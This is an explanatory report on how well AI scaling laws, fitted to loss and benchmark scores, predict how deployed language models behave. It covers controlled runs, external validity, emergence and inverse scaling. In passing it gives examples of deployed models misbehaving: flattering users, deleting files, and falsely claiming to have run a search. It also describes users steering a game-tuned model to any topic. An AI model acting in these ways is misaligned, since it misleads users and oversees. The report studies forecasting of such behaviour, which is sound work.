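# Whether AI scaling laws predict how deployed systems behave

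## What a scaling law states and what it holds fixed

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a machine-learning model's performance to its size, the amount of data, the computing power used for training, or the number of samples taken from the model. The best-known scaling laws concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use these laws to plan training runs that they can afford only once. But users, regulators and the developers' own safety staff usually want to know what a released system will do with real people, tools and data, and how often. How much scaling laws help answer these questions depends on what they measure and what the experimenters kept constant.

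### Loss, compute and the power law

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loss measures how badly those probabilities fit real text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, commonly estimated as six per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training text.

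The usual form of the law is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is loss, C is training compute, and E, A and α are constants that the researchers fit to a series of training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The remainder, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−α).

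*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated one of the most widely used laws of this family. Its constants imply E = 1.817 and α ≈ 0.178 for a developer who always divides the compute budget optimally between model size and data. At a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible part by about a third, to 0.104, but lowers the total by less than 3%, to 1.92. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. That is a real improvement, but it is hard to infer from it whether the larger model will flatter its users or delete their files.

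### Two laws, and a correction

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) reported that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. It concluded that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which drew on over 400 trained models, concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model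 with 280 billion parameters that had seen less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the two laws to the learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training takes smaller and smaller steps), which Kaplan's team had kept the same for all runs, however short. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law with that count and at Kaplan's small model sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. The Chinchilla law also needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues found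 that one of its three fits came from a routine that had stopped too early, and that its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Kaplan's curves fitted the team's own data well, but the advice drawn from them failed at model sizes the team had not trained.

Scaling exponents are easy to misread because their meaning depends on whether the fit includes the constant E. Kaplan and colleagues fitted compute without E and got 0.050, so ten times the compute cuts the whole loss by 11%. The 0.178 in the example above applies only to reducible loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published values and finds that nearly all studies that omit E get exponents near 0.05. Pearce and Song recommend including E, and *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural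 Networks* (2025) does so. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), E itself depends on both the training data and the test data.

The method can predict loss well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a law of this form to models trained by the same method as GPT-4, with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code with high accuracy. The prediction was for GPT-4 before OpenAI fine-tuned it on human feedback, a step the company credits with improving factuality and adherence to desired behaviour.

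Companies also deliberately depart from the optimal curve when they train models for products. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter minimises only training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may train a small model on far more text than that, because a small model is cheap to run.

### Three regularities under one name

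Everything so far comes from controlled training runs, in which researchers vary compute, model size or data and keep the rest of the recipe the same. Because of that control, more compute should move the next model along the same curve if the recipe doesn't change. But the control doesn't explain why the curve holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a scaling law can summarise behaviour without a complete causal mechanism behind it.

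People also use "scaling" to describe a curve drawn through successive released models, ordered by date or size. These comparisons do not hold other factors fixed, since a company may change the training data, the post-training, the tools and the amount of computation the model uses per answer between releases. The trend can still forecast well for years, but it cannot show which of these changes produced it, so it gives little warning of when it will change.

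A law over queries holds the model fixed. Researchers vary the number of queries or attempts on one finished model and study how the chance of at least one failure (or one success) grows. This setup is the closest to that of a company whose model answers millions of requests a day, though the result still depends on which queries the researchers chose.

### What the measurements hold fixed

In all these cases, each point on the curve comes from a test, often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examines how such conditions change in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Several of the changes described below come from that paper.

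- The mix of tasks. Testers choose it once. After release users choose it, and it shifts with new applications, world events and the seasons. In the ChatGPT data, the median variation in misbehaviour rates within a single model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) confound that comparison, but those updates are also something no scaling curve includes.
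- The wording of prompts. A benchmark uses one template or a few. Real users write carelessly, at length, in many languages, and sometimes with the aim of getting round a restriction.
- Tools. Measurements of loss involve none, and benchmarks supply a set that stays the same. A released agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, on files and services whose state changes as it works. Companies add new connectors after launch.
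- Users. Most tests contain no person at all, and many end after one answer. A real user replies, insists, changes the request or gives up, and learns over the weeks what the model will do.
- The number of samples. A test may draw thousands of answers, and a popular service produces them by the million. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of turning up in a sample of one million. Over a hundred million conversations it should happen about ten times.
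- The method of scoring. Loss needs only the next token, and an exam has an answer key. Production traffic, the conversations between a released model and its real users, has neither, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to label each answer. The rates they report are outputs of that grader, which they validated but which can still err.

Kaplan and colleagues found good evidence that the scaling law for loss survives a change of text. When they tested their models on books and encyclopaedia articles that differed from the training text, loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in step with loss on the training text. But those models were predicting prose that people had already written, whereas a deployed model writes its own text, and its earlier answers become part of what it responds to.

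### Direction, rate and new behaviour

"Predicting behaviour" covers three different forecasts. The first is whether a known behaviour will become more or less common in the next model. The second is the behaviour's rate, such as the number of conversations in 100,000 in which the model claims to have run a search that it did not run. The third is whether the model will do something that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues score these separately, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

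For rates, the team uses a multiplicative error, which is the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the forecast rate and r₂ the observed rate. If the forecast is 2 in 100,000 and the outcome is 6 in 100,000, the error is 3×. The error is the same if the two rates are swapped. These rates differ by only 0.004 percentage points, but over ten million conversations that is the difference between 200 incidents and 600. Because the ratio is undefined when a rate is zero, the team adds 0.5 to every count and 1 to every sample size. Zero cases in 100,000 then count as a rate of about 0.5 in 100,000.

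A forecast can be fairly accurate about a behaviour's rate and still be wrong about whether the rate will rise or fall. Suppose a behaviour occurs 4 times in 100,000 conversations with the current model, the forecast for the next model is 3, and the outcome is 6. The forecast is off by only a factor of 2, but the rate rose when it was forecast to fall. If the forecast had instead been 40 and the outcome 5, the direction would have been right but the rate off by a factor of 8. Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two models may care mostly about direction, whereas one staffing a response team needs the rate.

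Neither a curve fitted to a specific quantity nor the scaling law for loss predicts new behaviour. To fit a curve, someone must first have defined the quantity and measured it in earlier models, so there is nothing to extrapolate for a behaviour no one has identified. The law for loss forecasts loss very well, but predicting a particular behaviour also requires knowing how that behaviour relates to loss, which the law does not specify.

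### The early statement of the problem

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), written before ChatGPT existed, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a large model's loss over a broad body of text is predictable, but its particular capabilities, inputs and outputs are not. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly. They compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a given day. Simon, Kunin and colleagues, who are among the most optimistic about theory, accept a similar limit in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), where they expect a theory mainly of coarse aggregates and average cases.

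The best-known example in the paper is arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the version with 13 billion and 80% for the one with 175 billion. Some of that jump may come from scoring that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. The paper's argument about inputs holds even if abilities improve gradually. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

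Ganguli and colleagues then ran an experiment on a use they consider illegitimate. They gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. Accuracy rose with model size to 63%, near the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, but bias rose too. When the description included race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The data have known flaws, and the experiment is weak evidence about real courts. It does show an ability, and a related harm, that a developer would have found only by testing for them.

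Their evidence on outputs is more contested. They report that the toxicity of generated text (rude or disrespectful language, as scored by an automatic classifier) rises smoothly with model size. Hoffmann and colleagues compared 25,000 samples from Chinchilla with samples from Gopher and found almost no difference, with mean scores of 0.087 and 0.081. The designs differ, since Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with equal compute. But both papers also cite the earlier Gopher study, the first for a rise in toxicity with size and the second for a negligible effect. The most likely explanation is that Hoffmann and colleagues refer only to text generated without a prompt. If so, whether toxicity rises with size depends on whether the model is given a prompt, as it nearly always is in deployment.

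## Theory: when a law found under ideal conditions applies outside them

If toxicity rises with model size only when the model gets a prompt, the trend is a law with a condition attached. Philosophers of science call such laws *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) explains that laws in biology, psychology and economics seem to have exceptions, whereas philosophers traditionally took physics as their model and expected a law to be true everywhere. "Aspirin cures headaches" is a useful law, though it fails for some people and some headaches. It is hard to define "other things being equal" without allowing every failure as an exception, which would make the law true whatever aspirin did.

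### Where regular behaviour comes from

In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1999) argues that nearly all regular behaviour comes from nomological (law-producing) machines. A nomological machine is a fixed enough arrangement of parts, with stable enough capacities, that behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly in a stable enough environment. It also needs shielding from outside interference. The sun and a single planet form such a machine, and the planet traces an ellipse as long as no other large body pulls on it. In a short summary of her view, Cartwright writes that "imperfectly shielded machines give rise to shaky regularities".

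She also holds that scientists mostly know capacities, and that a capacity alone doesn't determine what happens. Two electrons repel each other, but she describes an apparatus with a magnetic field and an insulated chamber in which the repulsion leaves them closer together than they started. A tax on a product normally raises its price, but in a model economy with two products that interact in both production and consumption, the same tax can lower it. So the surroundings can change the direction of an effect as well as its size.

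A scaling experiment, shielded from everything except the factor that researchers vary, fits her description well. Deployment takes away much of that shielding.

Paul Teller (2004) makes a milder proposal in *The Law-Idealization*. He thinks there are few exact, true and general laws, perhaps none that anyone knows. Scientists instead have "regularity guides", his term for generalisations and models that come with conditions of application. A law in the traditional sense is an idealisation that leaves those conditions out. On this account, "loss falls as a power law in compute" is shorthand for a longer statement about a training recipe, a range of sizes and a body of text, and it is harmless as long as the people using it can state those conditions.

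### When disturbances can be added back

However, physicists predict extremely well with laws that are not strictly true. Kepler's third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to the size of its orbit, treats the planet's mass as negligible, which is only roughly right for Jupiter and Saturn. The error is small, and when astronomers need more accuracy they can add the pull of the other planets, because forces combine by a known rule, vector addition. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, the discrepancy led them to Neptune. The physicist Richard Feynman credited the discovery to confidence in Newton's law, whereas Cartwright says that astronomers had described the machine incorrectly. The disagreement makes little difference to prediction, because under either account astronomers could add the missing planet to the calculation.

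Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, describe adding disturbances back as extending the machine to include whatever was interfering with it. The larger description is more accurate but more complicated, and the exact arrangement it describes may seldom recur. A law fitted to one AI product, with its particular tools and customers, could be accurate but out of date by the next release.

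Which case AI resembles depends on the quantity being predicted. Loss looks like the planets, because it rose by a roughly constant amount when Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on different text, and a constant is easy to add back. The rate of a particular behaviour looks more like the tax. No known rule, comparable to vector addition, combines a model's failure rate in long conversations and its failure rate with file access to give its failure rate under both conditions. The disturbances may also be large, so their size has to be measured, as Williams and colleagues did for changed traffic and changed tools. An exact rule does exist for one disturbance, a change in the mix of situations that a model encounters.

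### The deployed rate as a sum over contexts

Divide everything a model is asked to do into contexts that do not overlap and that together cover all of its use. The deployed rate of a behaviour is then

R = Σₖ wₖ·rₖ

where wₖ is the share of use that falls in context k and rₖ is the rate of the behaviour in that context. This is true by definition. The average on a test is the same kind of sum, T = Σₖ vₖ·rₖ, but with shares vₖ that the testers chose.

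Suppose there are only two contexts, routine cases and awkward ones, and a small model and a large model have the following invented failure rates.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 10% | 4% |
| Awkward cases | 20% | 30% |
| Test average (90% routine, 10% awkward) | 11% | 6.6% |
| Rate in use (50% routine, 50% awkward) | 15% | 17% |

The large model fails about 40% less often than the small one on the test, but about 13% more often in use. Both models are the same in the two bottom rows, and no measurement was wrong. The large model fails more often than the small one once awkward cases make up more than 37.5% of use.

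A scaling law fitted to the test average could forecast the 6.6% perfectly and still not determine the deployed rate. It doesn't determine the wₖ, which depend on users, or the rₖ, because it supplies one equation for two unknowns. Rates of 4% and 30%, 7.3% and 0%, or 0% and 66% all give a test average of 6.6%. On the 50/50 mix, these pairs give 17%, 3.7% and 33% respectively, so a developer who knows only the test average can't narrow the deployed rate to less than a ninefold range.

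The sum also shows when the test average is safe to use. If no context is more than five times as common in use as on the test, and the rates within contexts stay the same, the deployed rate can be at most five times the test rate. This limit doesn't hold if the test left out a context that occurs in use. The direction of change is safer to predict than the rate. If the large model does better in every context, it will also do better on average under any mix of contexts, as long as both models face the same mix.

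But the mix of cases may depend on the model. Suppose instead that the large model fails in 5% of routine cases and 15% of awkward ones, beating the small model on both. If customers respond by giving it mostly awkward work, say 80%, it will fail 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the small model on its old 90/10 mix. A company that tracked only its overall failure rate would wrongly conclude that the large model was worse.

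The obvious remedy is to measure each rₖ separately and weight it by how often its context occurs in use. That works if rₖ is the same on the test as in use, which is more plausible when the contexts are narrow. A broad context such as "awkward cases" could cover very different things on a test and in a call centre. But narrower contexts leave fewer test cases for estimating each rate, much the same trade-off that Pemberton and Cartwright describe.

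### What extrapolation from small runs assumes

Social scientists use the term external validity for the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, apply it to research on large models, where nobody can afford to repeat the full-size experiment. They treat each question as one about cause and effect. Take a training recipe ψ, meaning everything a developer controls in training, and a change a to that recipe, such as more mathematical text. The effect of the change on an outcome y, such as a test score, is

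τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

which is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. Researchers who use small models measure this effect for a scaled-down recipe ψ′. The external validity of their result is the assumption that

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

or in words, that the change has the same effect at both sizes. A scaling law needs something a little weaker. The effect may vary with size, as long as it goes on varying in the way the curve describes.

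No number of small runs can establish either version. Only a larger run can, so König and colleagues say that announcing a "scaling law" usually means claiming external validity. The claim often holds for loss. They cite work at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. The claim holds less well when the training setup changes. Several groups found that their laws stopped holding when the composition of the training data changed, and another found that small runs became unreliable for choosing data when other training settings changed. If a behaviour appears only above a certain size, researchers cannot study it in experiments below that size.

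Small controlled runs have internal validity, meaning that the change being tested caused the difference they measure. Comparisons of released models lack this. Newer models reach a given score with less compute, possibly because of better architecture. But over the same years developers also tuned their training data towards the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, so release date is correlated with both explanations. Published scores are also a selected sample, since some laboratories test many variants privately and release the best result. To infer cause and effect from such data, researchers must assume that models with and without a feature do not otherwise differ in ways that matter, and they can't check this assumption with the same data.

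Replacing the outcome with a substitute that is easier to measure creates a different risk, which is that the study may not measure what it set out to measure. König and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity. For example, estimating a model's benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark fails for the most capable models, which developers are likely to care about most.

All of these assumptions concern the step from one training recipe to another, with the outcome held fixed. König and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after, because that doubt would remain even if researchers could afford the ideal experiment. Doubt about how the model behaves in use would remain too. A developer could train the full-size model, find that it falls exactly on the curve, and still not know the shares wₖ or the rates rₖ.

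### From a score to a claim about use

Research on how to draw conclusions about the world from test results began with psychological and educational testing. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt it to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. In their scheme, a measurement supports an interesting conclusion only together with assumptions. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the scores M of a set of models F, together with the assumptions A, imply the inference I. Anyone who draws a conclusion from a score should state it precisely, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They distinguish five kinds of inference.

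| Inference | What it concludes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The score would be similar on new items from the same source | Test items independent of the model; independent draws from one distribution; enough of them |
| Extrapolation | The score holds on other relevant benchmarks | Stable performance across related problems and data; scores that are informative across metrics |
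| Conceptualisation | The score holds for the task in general | A problem, data and a metric that represent the task |
| Predictability | The best score so far is the best possible | Diverse models; enough data; data that include the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a given way | A rule that reflects what they value, is fair across groups and does no wider harm |

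In the two-model example, the 6.6% figure supports a generalisation to more cases from the same 90/10 mix. A forecast for the 50/50 mix is an extrapolation, which requires performance to be stable between routine and awkward cases, and in this example it is not. A company deciding whether to release the model needs more than either the generalisation or the forecast.

The best evidence that extrapolation can work comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main measure of progress in computer vision. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. In another study, 16 models kept nearly the same order on other image-classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better, which this report calls direction, but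 not claims about absolute error rates elsewhere, which it calls rate.

Model rankings hold when the mix of inputs changes if the better models are better on most kinds of input, as was probably true of photographs for models that improved on ImageNet. This condition does not necessarily hold for every behaviour of a chatbot, because an unwanted behaviour may get worse as a model gets more capable. In the experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, accuracy and racial bias rose together.

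Poor predictions also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how American teenagers were doing, based on surveys that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. That score shows that life outcomes are inherently hard to predict only if the models were varied enough, the sample was large enough and the surveys asked about the right things. Similarly, if a scaling law fails to predict how often a deployed system behaves in a certain way, the forecaster may simply have left out a measurable factor, such as the mix of uses.

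Benchmark designers do not always supply the evidence that these inferences need. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced suitable language-model benchmarks. Of these papers, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity, but only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% used at least some random sampling, the most direct way to make test shares match those of a defined population.

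These figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers did not argue that it was. The reviewers also agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect, on 46 papers that they reviewed twice). Bean and colleagues give an example of how a reasonable choice of items can mislead. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score on them does not predict how it will do with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. In the notation above, large numbers have a share vₖ close to zero in the exam, but they have a larger share in the questions of someone using a chatbot for their accounts.

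### What the law for loss explains

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) ask what scaling laws imply about abilities that have not yet appeared. They separate two claims that people call the "scaling hypothesis". The weak claim is the scaling law for loss, which is testable because loss might not fall in the next model. The strong claim is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that no result could refute the strong claim, since it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If the next model shows no new abilities, a supporter can still expect them in the one after.

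They call the weak hypothesis uninteresting because people care about loss only for its supposed link to ability. That seems too harsh for a law that engineers rely on, but they are right that it doesn't explain the link. The usual explanation, which they call the compression hypothesis, is that a model can't predict unseen text from memory, so it has to learn compact regularities that amount to a model of whatever produced the text. There is some support for this from a model trained on the board game Othello, which researchers found had an internal representation of the board that affected the moves it produced. But such findings are about particular models and regularities, and we can't tell from a fall in loss which regularities a model has learned.

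The abilities are also hard to measure. Tests of human intelligence work partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, and because psychologists have some idea what the abilities are for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no comparable basis for giving the same tests to a language model, and they regard the IQ scores that journalists have reported for chatbots as effectively meaningless. They recommend that researchers name the abilities they expect, use several metrics, and register their predictions before the larger model exists. Claims about how scaling affects the named abilities would then be as easy to refute as claims about loss.

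## Training experiments: from loss to task scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores meet most of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's demands. Researchers name a task, train small models, predict a larger model's score and then train the larger model, so the prediction can turn out wrong. A benchmark score is still very different from deployed behaviour, but it is closer to it than loss is. If a scaling law for loss can't reliably predict benchmark scores, it is unlikely to predict what a model does with real users.

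### The two-step forecast

The usual method starts with the scaling law for loss, which researchers fit to small training runs. They then fit another curve that turns loss into a score. This is often a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

S(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest attainable score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is. Researchers forecast a large model's score by predicting its loss from its training compute, then its score from that loss.

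On a four-option exam, b is 25% and a is 75%. Suppose that L₀ = 1.92 and k = 40 (invented values). In the earlier Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowered loss from 1.97 to 1.92, which here raises the score from 34% to 62.5%. If the forecast loss is 1.93 instead of 1.92, an error of half a percent, the forecast score is 55%, which is 7 points too low. Small runs may not show the curve at all, because every model with a loss above 2.1 scores within 0.1 points of guessing. Researchers whose largest run stopped there couldn't tell where scores would start to rise or how steeply.

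*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that such fits rest on two overly rigid assumptions. The first is that average loss on validation text (text kept out of training) is enough to predict the score on every task. The second is that the relationship between loss and score is logistic.

Average loss predicts task scores poorly when models differ in more than scale. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from six families on six hard reasoning benchmarks. The models' ranking by loss on web text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking by score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These models had different training data and post-training, so loss should predict scores better in a controlled series of runs.

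Even within a single training run, the accuracy of forecasts varied between benchmarks. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to early checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and predicted its scores on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. Predictions from loss were off by 5.9 percentage points on average. The error was 0.1 points on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and 9.4 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. The HellaSwag error was large even though the curve had fitted the early checkpoints well.

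Their alternative is to give the model a worked solution and measure how well it predicts each token, since a model that can't yet solve a problem may still give the right steps a high probability. This cut the average error in predicted task scores to 2.4 points. But it was the most accurate method on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one of the others it was off by 6.9 points while a curve based on compute alone was almost exact.

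The two-step method can work well when the intermediate loss is measured on the task itself. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits separate curves for only the 17 of 22 tasks that passed a filter. For each task, it predicts loss on the correct answers from compute, then accuracy from that loss. It then converts the average into a score for all 22 tasks. The forecast for one larger model was 0.3837, and the observed score was 0.3865.

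### How often loss predicts the score

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common well-behaved tasks are. They re-analysed results from Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of web text and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

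y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the validation loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. The other 28 fell into five groups. On some tasks, scores got worse as loss improved (inverse scaling), and on others they changed direction part-way. Some were too noisy to fit closely, and some had no visible trend. In the last group, which the paper calls breakthrough scaling, scores followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning.

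The 39% figure counts only tasks that follow one simple scaling law, and a logistic curve might fit some of the rest. It also depends on judgement, because the paper sorts tasks by the shape of their curves and gives no numerical cutoff. Even so, the tasks came from well-known benchmarks and were not chosen to make scaling laws look bad, so a developer who assumes a new task will follow that law will often be wrong.

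The choice of validation text can also change which training data appears better. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, both large text collections. When Lourie and colleagues plotted the models' HellaSwag scores against loss on C4, the two sets of models followed the same curve. When they plotted the same scores against loss on program code, the C4 models appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models appeared better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models appeared better when it was measured on code. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it predicts code worse than its general ability would suggest.

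The relationship between loss and task scores can also differ between laboratories. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues (2025) on ten shared tasks, measuring loss on C4 for both. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, Gadre's scores changed direction as loss fell, while Magnusson's closely followed a scaling law. The two teams had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, Magnusson's results showed no trend, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues left another task out of their analysis because the software behind some of Gadre's tests contained wrong answers for that task.

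These counterexamples don't show that scores are unpredictable in principle. Lourie and colleagues say better methods may overcome the problem. For now, they advise researchers to check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Breakthrough tasks are central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". Wei and colleagues (2022) used this term for abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, scores stay at chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

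Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.70 to 0.80 adds about one point to the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 70. At 0.70, a model would on average get less than one answer right on a 500-question test, so it would seem to lack the ability. A plot of accuracy per token would show steady improvement. When Schaeffer's team re-plotted published results with continuous measures of this kind, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

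Schaeffer's team accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist, and Lourie and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. An all-or-nothing scoring rule can't explain these changes. But they involve the statistics of text, so they don't show that the well-known jumps in test scores had the same cause.

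Much of the dispute is about why scores jump, which may not matter to users. Someone who needs a complete line of working code gets little from one with 18 of its 20 tokens correct, so for them the rise from 12% to 82% is a real change in what the model can do. The same arithmetic applies to agents, whose success depends on the length of the task. If Schaeffer's team is right, forecasters have a smooth trend to extrapolate, but abilities may still appear abruptly in deployed systems.

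### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is a more direct problem for forecasts, because performance falls with scale when it is expected to rise. Early examples came mostly from tasks built to expose failures. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for inverse scaling in individual questions from five ordinary benchmarks covering mathematics, science, reading and common sense.

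The study tested 31 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems. It compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with models of at least 70 billion. The larger models did better on 48.1% of the problems. On 115 problems (7.7%), the smaller models did better, by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

Hakim suspected that the larger models were making mistakes because their answers were too long. To test this, he gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with different instructions. With the standard prompt, the small models got 84.4% right and the large ones 40.2%. When the prompt limited the length of answers (to under 50 words for mathematics, for example), the large models rose to 66.5% and the small ones fell by about 3 points. The gap shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8.

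With brief answers, the large models overtook the small ones on two benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the large models went from trailing by 13.1 points to leading by 7.7. On the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, they went from trailing by 27.3 points to leading by 15.9. On BoolQ, brevity slightly widened the gap, perhaps because the model has to combine information from several sentences.

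The experiment is good evidence that the instruction matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The reversals come from only 13 GSM8K problems and 11 MMLU problems. Large models had already done unusually badly on all 115 problems, so some improvement under any new prompt would be unsurprising. Hakim also chose large models partly for their tendency to over-explain, and calls the two-thirds reduction in the gap an upper bound. Two of these models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were below the study's 70-billion threshold for large models.

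A benchmark with a single prompt template would have shown inverse scaling on these problems, but much less of it if the template had asked for short answers. A forecast of which model will do better in a product must therefore specify the product's instructions as well as the task.

### Forecasting scores directly from compute

Some researchers skip loss and fit a curve directly from training compute to task score. OpenAI made an early forecast this way for GPT-4, in addition to its forecast of loss. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the company fitted a power law to smaller models and extrapolated from a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

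The GPT-4 Technical Report forecast the mean log pass rate, which is the logarithm of the share of attempts that succeed on each problem, averaged over problems. This measure changes smoothly with scale, but it does not determine the average pass rate, which is the ordinary score. Two problems with pass rates of 50% each have the same mean log pass rate as two with 25% and 100%, but the first pair averages 50% and the second 62.5%. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the overall trend was smooth.

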